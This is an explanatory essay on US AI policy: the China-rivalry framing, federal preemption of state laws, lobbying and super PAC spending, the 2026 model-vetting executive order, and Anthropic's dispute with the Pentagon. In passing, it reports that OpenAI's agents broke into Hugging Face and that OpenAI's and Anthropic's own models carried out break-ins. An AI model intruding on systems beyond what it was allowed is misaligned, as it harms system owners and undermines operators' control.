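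The firms' requests could raise or lower these bills. Faster permits for power plants and transmission lines would add supply and lower prices. Connecting data centres sooner without new supply would raise prices, unless the data centres cut their use at peak times, as OpenAI suggested. New demand can also help other customers by spreading the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster.

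The argument from competition with China is a reason to share the cost of data centres more widely. If a data centre in Virginia protects the whole country from China, people in Oregon benefit as much as Virginians do. Paying from the federal budget would then be fairer than charging Virginians through their electricity bills, and Congress would have to vote on the amount.

People who live near data centres may also have to breathe polluted air, whether or not they use AI. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre partly with gas turbines that had no air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them in spring 2025. Local officials said temporary turbines didn't need permits, but in July 2025 the county issued permits for 15.

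Under a broad copyright exception, authors and publishers would lose the chance to sell permission to train on their work. Some already sell it. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year training licence, and News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI that the Wall Street Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years.

A licence fee mostly moves money from one American to another, so abolishing it would have little effect on the country's net benefit unless lower pay led people to write less. The stronger objection is that abolishing it would be unfair to authors. They would get nothing for supplying material that the firms call vital to national security, even though the firms pay for their chips and electricity, which they also call vital.

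Costs to workers are harder to connect to any particular request. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece, says that Meta, Amazon and Salesforce have laid off thousands of people while arguing that AI can take over the work. Refusing OpenAI a tax credit would not have saved those jobs. Measures that speed up the use of AI probably bring both productivity gains and layoffs sooner, but they don't determine whether the people who gain will help those who lose. Common Dreams cites a Harris poll from May 2026 in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted government to fund programmes for workers who have to change jobs.

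Preemption affects people more directly, because some state laws cover AI in hiring, lending and housing. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that such systems did not discriminate illegally. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on notifying the people affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

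A job applicant in Colorado may learn that software helped to reject her, but companies have fewer duties to check the software for bias beforehand. Her loss is hard to measure in dollars, so it is easy to leave out of a calculation that includes the companies' compliance costs.

### Treating AI policy as a matter of survival

In 1998 the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published a theory of securitisation, the process by which an issue leaves ordinary politics. Their central claim is that an issue becomes a security issue when someone successfully presents it as an existential threat that calls for extraordinary measures, according to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI policy in the United States, Europe and China.

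*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) describes a "securitising move", in which a person with authority says that a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation, is too urgent for normal procedures. The move succeeds if an audience, such as the legislature or the public, accepts the claim and tolerates measures outside those procedures.

For example, if a minister says that a steel tariff would save 5,000 jobs, people can check the number. If she says instead that the country can't survive without its own steel, anyone who asks how many jobs the tariff would save may seem not to care about the country.

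Gilad Abiri applies this idea to AI in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that security language turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. At the Senate's May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race", Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This framing made it hard to consider a rule that would delay developers by a few days and prevent some harm.

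Earlier hearings show a milder version of the same pattern. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* finds that the 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Academics, news publishers and an election official also testified, but nobody spoke for electricity customers, neighbours of data centres or trade unions. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and asked how America could promote AI that strengthens democracy. Leach thinks linking AI to American values in this way discourages criticism of the companies.

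She also noticed that companies contradicted themselves in their testimony, presenting AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that anything beyond light rules might hold it back. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in the same hearings that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". He also asked senators to balance national security considerations against "preserving the U.S. lead". In that wording, the lead and national security are separate goals that can conflict, which is a more careful position than the usual argument from rivalry.

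The AI Action Plan of July 2025 takes its language of survival from President Trump. Its preamble quotes him calling it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*. But many of the proposed measures are ordinary. In the excerpts in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), federal agencies would review their regulations and consider a state's AI rules when awarding money for AI. The plan also says that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". The plan is therefore a clear example of a securitising move, but a weaker example of a government setting normal procedure aside.

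Some matters really are questions of survival, and this is the best reply to people who use the theory to criticize claims of danger. Britain postponed its general election during the Second World War, and few people now think the government exaggerated the German threat. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde explain how a claim of danger gains acceptance, but their theory can't show whether the danger exists. If a Chinese laboratory were close to a system that could disable American power stations, officials would be right to call it a threat to the nation and to act quickly.

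However, some people warn that AI itself threatens American survival. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes an American policymaker who said the country must not ignore scientists' warnings about "the end of humanity". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the United States and China both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. Sloan (2026), in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, reports that Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" while stressing competition with China. Trump may be right about which danger is greater, but he needs evidence to show it, because both sides can say that survival is at stake.

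A real emergency justifies only measures that help meet it. Britain's wartime Parliament had to renew the postponement of the election every year, but the proposal that reached the Senate in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, even in areas, such as robocalls, that have little to do with China.

### The Senate rejects a moratorium

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, put the ten-year moratorium into a large budget bill. A revised version would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving federal broadband money. In the press release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, put the amount at stake at $42 billion and said that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the proposal.

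Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, but she withdrew her support. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

Senators opposed preemption less strongly than the vote count suggests. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* recounts that Cruz himself backed the amendment once the compromise had collapsed. Axios' *Senate strikes AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Republican opponents valued their own states' AI laws and worried about the broadband money. Blackburn objected that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections. So the vote doesn't show that senators rejected the argument from rivalry with China. But the argument didn't persuade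 them to give up protections at home for nothing in return, even though the "Winning the AI Race" hearing had taken place less than two months earlier.

### The order against state laws

In November 2025, during a new attempt at preemption, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). On 11 December Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order, which does not name China, says that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

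The order set several agencies to work:

- The attorney general had to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for part of the broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
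- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety, on states' own use of AI and, for the most part, on data centres.

Under the order, a national framework should also respect copyright, so even when the administration was most sympathetic, it did not adopt all of OpenAI's requests.

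A president can direct federal lawyers and set some conditions on grants, but he can't repeal a state law by executive order. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, has raised this objection at each step. A year later, the administration had produced a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, but Congress had passed no preemption law. The threat of lawsuits and lost grants may still change what states do. Colorado rewrote its law after the Justice Department challenged it, although the lawsuits may not have been the only reason.

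State officials objected to the process as well as the outcome. The National Conference of State Legislatures said efforts to override state AI laws "undermine the democratic process", according to MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation wrong* (2025). In NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, five associations of state and local officials said the existing laws came out of working groups, public hearings and bipartisan drafting.

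State policymaking isn't free of company influence either. *Dem Governors Gathered With AI Lobbyists Ahead of Trump Preemption EO* (Moore and Shaw, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta sent lobbyists to a meeting of Democratic governors at a luxury resort in Phoenix days before Trump signed the preemption order. Another fair objection to letting states decide is that if every developer follows California's safety rules, those rules affect people in Texas, who can't vote in California.

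That objection supports a decision by Congress, where both states are represented, but gives much less support to an executive order issued after Congress refused to act. A federal law limiting the states would have a stronger claim to obedience under the fair-decision test than the order has, even if their terms were identical.

### The governors' principles

In October 2026 Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, began forming a group of governors from both parties. He argued that they could not "just sit on our hands" while Washington failed to act. In the month before, governors in five states had issued orders or taken other steps to set standards for AI.

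The governors published their AI principles on 22 November. They propose that the federal government deal with national and international risks from AI development, while states protect their residents and govern how people and organisations use AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’: US governors set AI principles*). They also asked for help for workers, safeguards that match credible evidence of risk, and rules that don't favour large companies over small ones. They want advanced models to be independently reviewed and developers to report serious incidents.

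It is sensible to leave each decision to the government whose people it affects. A model that could help someone attack the power grid endangers every state, so the national government should handle it. A school in Indiana that uses AI to grade essays mainly affects people in Indiana. Cases between these two are harder. For example, a state rule about how a chatbot treats children can force a developer to change the model itself, which can affect users in other states.

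The governors also appealed to the rivalry with China. Their group is called the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). In their principles, they say the United States will not win the race unless the public trusts AI to be safe and to benefit people, according to Townhall (2026), a conservative news site. The claim is plausible, since people who distrust AI are less likely to use it or to accept a data centre nearby. But it needs evidence as much as OpenAI's claim that state laws endanger the US lead.

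Industry groups object mainly to inconsistent rules. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks but opposed a proposed three-year limit on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

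Some state officials would rather leave this work to Washington. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* cites Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator who would prefer a strong federal law on catastrophic risk to fifty state ones. He said states had "no choice" but to fill the gap. So state and industry representatives agree more than the lawsuits suggest about having Washington set national standards. They disagree about how strict the standards should be and, in the bills now before Congress, whether states may go further.

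### What Americans choose in polls

Many polls find that Americans are uneasy about AI. According to Common Dreams, a Pew survey published in March 2026 found that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That spring, Gallup found that 71 per cent opposed building AI data centres in their area. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the autumn, three in four said AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm. None of these questions involved a trade-off, so the answers don't show how respondents would weigh safety against speed.

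Two older polls did offer a choice. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against rivals such as China. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution, surveyed about 1,000 Americans in late June 2024. The options below closely follow the polls' wording.

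| Poll | The cautious option | The fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules | 80% cautious, 9% fast |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Take a careful, controlled approach and keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% cautious in both parties |
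| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Use America's advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% cautious, 23% fast |

Gallup's result is the most convincing because its sponsor had no obvious reason to want it. But Gallup did not mention China in the question. It asked whether people would accept slower development, which is easier to accept than a rival's victory, and it described the rules as protecting data security, which almost everyone wants.

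The AI Policy Institute asked the same sample two questions, and support for caution was 75 per cent on the first and 50 per cent on the second. In the first, the cautious option also kept dangerous tools away from America's enemies, so respondents could choose it for national security reasons. The second referred to China and the prospect of a decisive advantage. Its cautious option was also far more ambitious, since it meant stopping every country from building powerful AI rather than being careful at home. The difference in support therefore can't show how much the mention of China mattered. Even on the second question, the cautious option had about twice as much support as the fast one.

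These results count against the claim that the public wants government to put speed first. They are weaker evidence of how people view any particular law, because neither poll told people how much delay the rules would cause. Someone might give up a week of the American lead for better safety testing but refuse to give up six months.

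## Whether government should take the firms' word

Officials deciding on a policy request rarely know how much delay a rule would cause. Often the only estimate comes from the company that wants to avoid the rule. According to premise 6, officials should accept the company's judgment.

### Reasons to defer

The company that builds a model is the first to find out what it can do. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding ways into other people's software. Few officials could have reached that judgment themselves, and an official who overruled Anthropic on what Mythos could do would have been guessing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the government's testers at CAISI did not necessarily have access to classified information or the security agencies' skill in advanced hacking.

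Government is also slow. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubt that CAISI has enough staff to review every new model, and cite an analyst who counted six releases in three months. Trump's June 2026 order on testing models gave agencies 60 days to set up the process. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the 60 days were over, although OpenAI was also slow to notice.

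A mistaken rule may also be hard to undo. Agencies hire people to enforce it, and companies that have paid to comply may want to keep it because it burdens newcomers. If a bad rule would last ten years, it makes sense to wait a year for better evidence, as long as little can go wrong in that year. That is doubtful for frontier AI, because a foreign government could steal a model in that time and nobody could take it back. AI rules also haven't proved very permanent so far, and Colorado, for example, replaced its AI Act after two years.

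A firm that deals with the same officials for years has a reason to avoid getting caught in a lie. This makes its claims more reliable on matters the officials can check later, such as the date of its next release. It does little to make the firm's forecast of how China would respond to a proposed law more reliable, because officials can't check that forecast if Congress never passes the law.

### What the firms are expert in

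These reasons justify trusting a company on some matters and not on others, and a single sentence can mix the two. Suppose a company tells Congress that China will catch up if a 90-day review delays its next model. That warning combines four claims:

| Claim | Who can judge it best |
|---|---|
| The review would delay the release by 90 days | The company, which knows its own schedule |
| Chinese laboratories are about seven months behind | Independent testers for released models, and perhaps intelligence agencies for unreleased ones |
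| Those laboratories would keep advancing during the delay | Nobody knows this well |
| The lost time matters more than the dangers a review would find | Officials who answer to voters |

The company has a clear advantage only on the first claim. It also knows something about the third, because it can see the fake accounts that Chinese laboratories use to distil its models. But it can't see their original research, and most of what it knows about their progress comes from public models that anyone can test.

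The last claim is a judgment about acceptable risk. Patients rely on a surgeon to estimate the odds that an operation will succeed, but they decide for themselves whether those odds are good enough. Similarly, a company's engineers can estimate how often a model would help a criminal attack a hospital, but they aren't trained to judge how many such attacks the country should accept for another month's lead over China.

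Even on technical matters, a company's advantage over government may come from access to the model rather than greater skill. According to Kahn, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and agreed with OpenAI's testers that it was almost as capable as Mythos. Officials with that access and good staff would have less reason to take a company's word.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists the amounts in their filings as $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million, or about $5.8 million in all. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. The companies use different accounting methods, so neither total is exact. Nvidia's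 increase is the most striking, from $640,000 in all of 2024 to just over $6 million in the first nine months of 2026.

Older technology companies spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, roughly the same as in earlier years.

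The industry put far more money into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, by one tracker's count. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing.

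The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Either total is more than three times what Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together reported spending on lobbying in one quarter. Bores lost, though the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

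After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Brockman and his wife had by then backed out of giving a second $25 million, and he called the committee a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

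These sums show how much the companies think is at stake for them, but not whether their lobbying worked. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a filing records what a company spent and which subjects it raised, but not whether it changed a decision or even which side it took.

### Capture and selective disclosure

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the public policy meant to govern it toward its own interest. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual result of regulation, because an industry has more reason than the public to influence its rules. Suppose a rule change saves one company $50 million a year and costs 300 million people 50 cents each. The country loses a net $100 million. But the company can afford to send lobbyists to Washington, while hardly anyone would write to a senator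 over 50 cents.

An industry can capture officials without bribing them. Officials who get most of their facts from the industry's staff may come to see problems as the industry does, and some hope to work there later. Capture of this kind is hard to prove, because an official who agrees with a company after hearing only from that company may sincerely believe that he has judged the matter for himself.

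Competition between firms gives some protection against exaggerated claims, since each firm has a reason to expose the others'. Public First's spending on Bores shows that some of the money supports regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, complained that all of it was on the side of no regulation. Still, both networks depend on people who make or invest in AI, so an official who listened to both would hear two views about how to regulate frontier AI firms and perhaps nothing about electricity bills.

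A company can also mislead officials without saying anything false. Suppose it studies how a proposed rule would affect ten of its projects and finds that the rule would delay nine by a few days and one by four months. If it tells Congress only about the four-month delay, Congress will greatly overestimate how much the rule would slow the company's work.

Two cases also call for caution. Huang said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, and OpenAI limited its outside investigators to one week. Neither necessarily lied, but officials who relied on them alone would have known too little.

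### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, called Anthropic's paper on competition with China self-serving and said the company wanted a "regulatory thicket that only Anthropic can navigate". *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leamer's group is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future and can run advertisements without naming its donors. Anyone who rejects Anthropic's argument because of who pays for it has to reject Leamer's too, and learns nothing about China by doing so.

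An interested party's argument can be as good as anyone else's if it gives its evidence. Leamer's better point is that most businesses don't need the best model, so one with 80 per cent of its capability at 20 per cent of the cost would win far more customers. Officials don't have to trust him on this, because they can check what businesses actually buy. They can test Anthropic's claim that the most capable models will drive adoption in the same way.

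A speaker's motive matters when he offers no evidence beyond his word. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a proposed rule would seriously slow American laboratories. She asks an independent expert, who warns of a serious slowdown 90 per cent of the time when the rule would cause one and 10 per cent of the time when it wouldn't. If the expert gives that warning, she should raise her estimate to 79 per cent by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

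A company that dislikes the rule might give the same warning 95 per cent of the time when the harm is real and 80 per cent of the time when it isn't. Its warning should raise her estimate only to about 34 per cent, because the company would probably have given it even if the harm weren't real. If the company admitted that it could tolerate the rule, her estimate should fall to about 10 per cent. An interested party's statement is therefore most informative when it goes against that party's interest.

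### The order that Trump pulled in May 2026

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called an urgent meeting with bank chiefs about the risks, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Officials from several agencies then spent weeks negotiating an executive order. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the next day.

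Most of the draft was about protecting the government's own computers, but one section directed agencies to design a voluntary review for powerful new models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government would help to choose. These partners could then find and fix weaknesses in their software before the public got the model. The draft stated that nothing in this section authorised a compulsory licence or approval.

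The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and, according to accounts that Kahn cites, told him that the voluntary review would work like a licensing system and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week, Sacks had attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening.

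Trump's explanation to reporters was that the United States was "leading China" and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

Trump offered no estimate of the danger, but the formula for a delay gives a rough one. If Chinese laboratories advanced at full speed while Americans waited, a 90-day review of every model would reduce a seven-month public lead to about four months. If the later American releases also delayed the Chinese laboratories by 45 days, the lead would be about five and a half months. Those are serious losses for a country that wants to sell its models abroad. But under the review Trump was about to approve, companies could decline to take part or use fewer than 90 days, and they could go on using their models internally. His worry would have been much better justified if the review had been compulsory.

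Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the 90 days would make a company that took part release its model later than one that didn't, but they think the delay was justified. They also argue that cancelling the order would not keep government out of AI, because officials would still make demands case by case. Kahn gives the example of the White House reportedly stopping Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but not examining OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5 as closely.

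### What changed by 2 June

On 1 June Bessent, Sacks and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met at the White House. Sacks backed a revised text with a shorter review, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Downsized AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and Trump signed it the next day without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days, instead of 90, before the developer releases it to other trusted partners.

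The objectors can be shown to have gained only 60 days. Little else changed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to the leaked May draft. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) relays a claim that Sacks also secured the voluntary framework and the ban on compulsory licensing, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, confirms that both were already in the draft.

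By the same rough formula, those 60 days amount to between one and two months of public lead if every developer uses the full period. That is more than any existing state law is likely to take away. But the agencies also lost two-thirds of their time to examine a model and help protect hospitals and banks from it. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much testing the agencies can do in 30 days, so it's hard to say which loss is greater.

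The companies were happier with the signed order than critics were. Altman said it "gets the balance right", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, and Google and Anthropic also welcomed it. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute feared that officials would use a supposedly voluntary process to gain control over AI.

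### To whom the government deferred

It would be wrong to say that the White House deferred to the AI industry, because the industry had no single view:

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Favoured the voluntary review |
| Musk and Zuckerberg | Lobbied Trump against the May draft |
| Sacks | Opposed the May draft, then backed 30 days |
| Technology companies, in Hürriyet Daily News | A review of 14 days |
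| National security officials, in Tech Times | A review of 90 days |
| Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters | Compulsory testing and approval |

Trump sided with three people who could reach him by phone. One had left his White House post and worked as an investor, and the other two ran companies whose models the government might have reviewed. They may have been right, but no report suggests that anyone asked them how many weeks the review would take off the US lead over China, or asked CAISI to check their answer.

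Trump may not have deferred even to the callers. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that the president "just hates regulation". If so, the callers told him what he already believed, and he agreed without giving their word any special weight. The final 30 days look more like a compromise between the security officials' 90 days and the companies' 14.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the review deserves some extra weight because their models were the most likely to qualify at the time. But they had less to lose than it seems, since both already limited access to their best hacking models and shared models with CAISI. The order would mainly have encouraged competitors to do the same.

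### When the firms asked for restraint

In September 2026 the positions reversed. Amodei, Altman and other heads of AI companies backed a slower pace of development, and OpenAI asked for mandatory rules. Trump refused, again citing China. At the end of the month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House instead.

Anyone who thought OpenAI's judgment justified relief from state laws in March 2025 should have thought it justified federal laws eighteen months later. A defender of deference could answer that the firms disagree, as they did over the May order, but officials would then have to choose between them.

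He could also say that the president knows things about China that Altman doesn't. That is quite possible, because the president receives intelligence reports. It is also a reason for the president to judge the rivalry for himself, whatever the firms ask for, including lighter rules.

A more principled answer is that government needs a better reason to restrict people than to leave them alone. A company can slow down without a law. It needs a law only to make its competitors slow down too, and they haven't agreed to that. On this view, officials may accept a firm's request for freedom more readily than its request for a rule. But this argument rests on liberty, and would apply even if the firms knew nothing about AI. It also doesn't support requests for loans, tax credits or protection from lawsuits by people a model has harmed.

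To be consistent, someone who defends deferring to AI firms has to take their requests for restraint as seriously as their requests for help. This doesn't require granting every request, since deference comes in degrees and other evidence may outweigh a firm's word.

Trump was therefore entitled to overrule the firms, just as an official would be entitled to refuse them a subsidy. But his decision has the same weakness as OpenAI's March 2025 submission, because "whoever wins AI wins" doesn't show how much a slower pace would shrink the lead. Amodei's position also needs more support. He wants a slower pace and a lead "as large as possible", which are compatible only if something else, such as a chip shortage, slows China too.

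### Whether restraint was against the firms' interest

A request for restraint deserves more trust if it would cost the company money. This one seems likely to, because a slower pace would delay products. Anthropic had also filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, according to Tech Times, and companies in that position usually want to promise investors rapid growth.

But rules can protect companies that already lead. Suppose a licensing law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $40 million. The large company might gain more when competitors drop out than it pays to comply. Leamer accuses Anthropic of wanting this kind of protection.

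An agreed slowdown could be profitable too. If the five leading companies each trained one large model a year instead of two, they would save a lot of money, and none would lose customers to the others. Infobae reports that OpenAI was lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 for antitrust protection so that competitors could share information. OpenAI's account of its July incident prompted Anthropic to discover an incident of its own, which is a good reason for such protection. But companies allowed to share safety warnings could also be tempted to discuss release dates and prices.

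The firms had other reasons to ask for rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their own models that summer, and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from both. A company that expects regulation may prefer to help write it. A single mandatory federal law might also replace stricter state laws, an outcome OpenAI had wanted since at least 2025.

This doesn't show that Amodei or Altman was insincere, but it means officials must read the details of their request before accepting that it goes against their companies' interests. California's SB 53, for instance, spares developers below a revenue threshold most of its duties, so a company that supports such a law is less likely to be using it to keep start-ups out. Officials should be more suspicious of a proposal that would let the leading labs agree among themselves on the pace of development.

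### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the government also cited national security to act against a leading firm's wishes. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy that limited some uses. According to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted that September on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

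On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the military's supply chain. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk". His department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in department work.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judge held that the first law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The judge also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

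On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law, two to one. That law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority decided Anthropic does when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They found no evidence that the department had punished the company for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

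Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Former security officials, including former CIA head Leon Panetta, supported the company, arguing that its position strengthens America's edge in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank close to Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. The government filed its opposition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with no decision announced, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

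The Pentagon had no duty to defer to Anthropic about what the military needs. A customer can insist on a product without limits and buy from someone else if the seller refuses. The designation went further by also stopping other companies from using Claude in their defence work. The court accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure, such as a system-by-system review of Claude's uses, was reasonably available.

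Anthropic's expertise also matters more for some questions in the dispute than for others. Whether Claude is reliable enough to choose a target without a human is partly a technical question, and few people know more about it than Claude's makers. Congress and the courts should decide how far the government may watch its own citizens, and Anthropic's opinion on that deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

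Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of sincerity than a call for new rules, because the company gave up a contract over it. It may have lost little by refusing, though. The judges noted that Anthropic's reported value had risen above $900 billion since the ban, and some customers may have admired its stand.

If the ruling stands, AI companies that sell to the military will know they can be excluded because of a safety limit in a model. Some may build fewer limits or say less about the ones they build. Officials would then hear less from the firms about what their models can't safely do, the subject on which the firms' word is most useful.

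## How government can weigh a request without deferring

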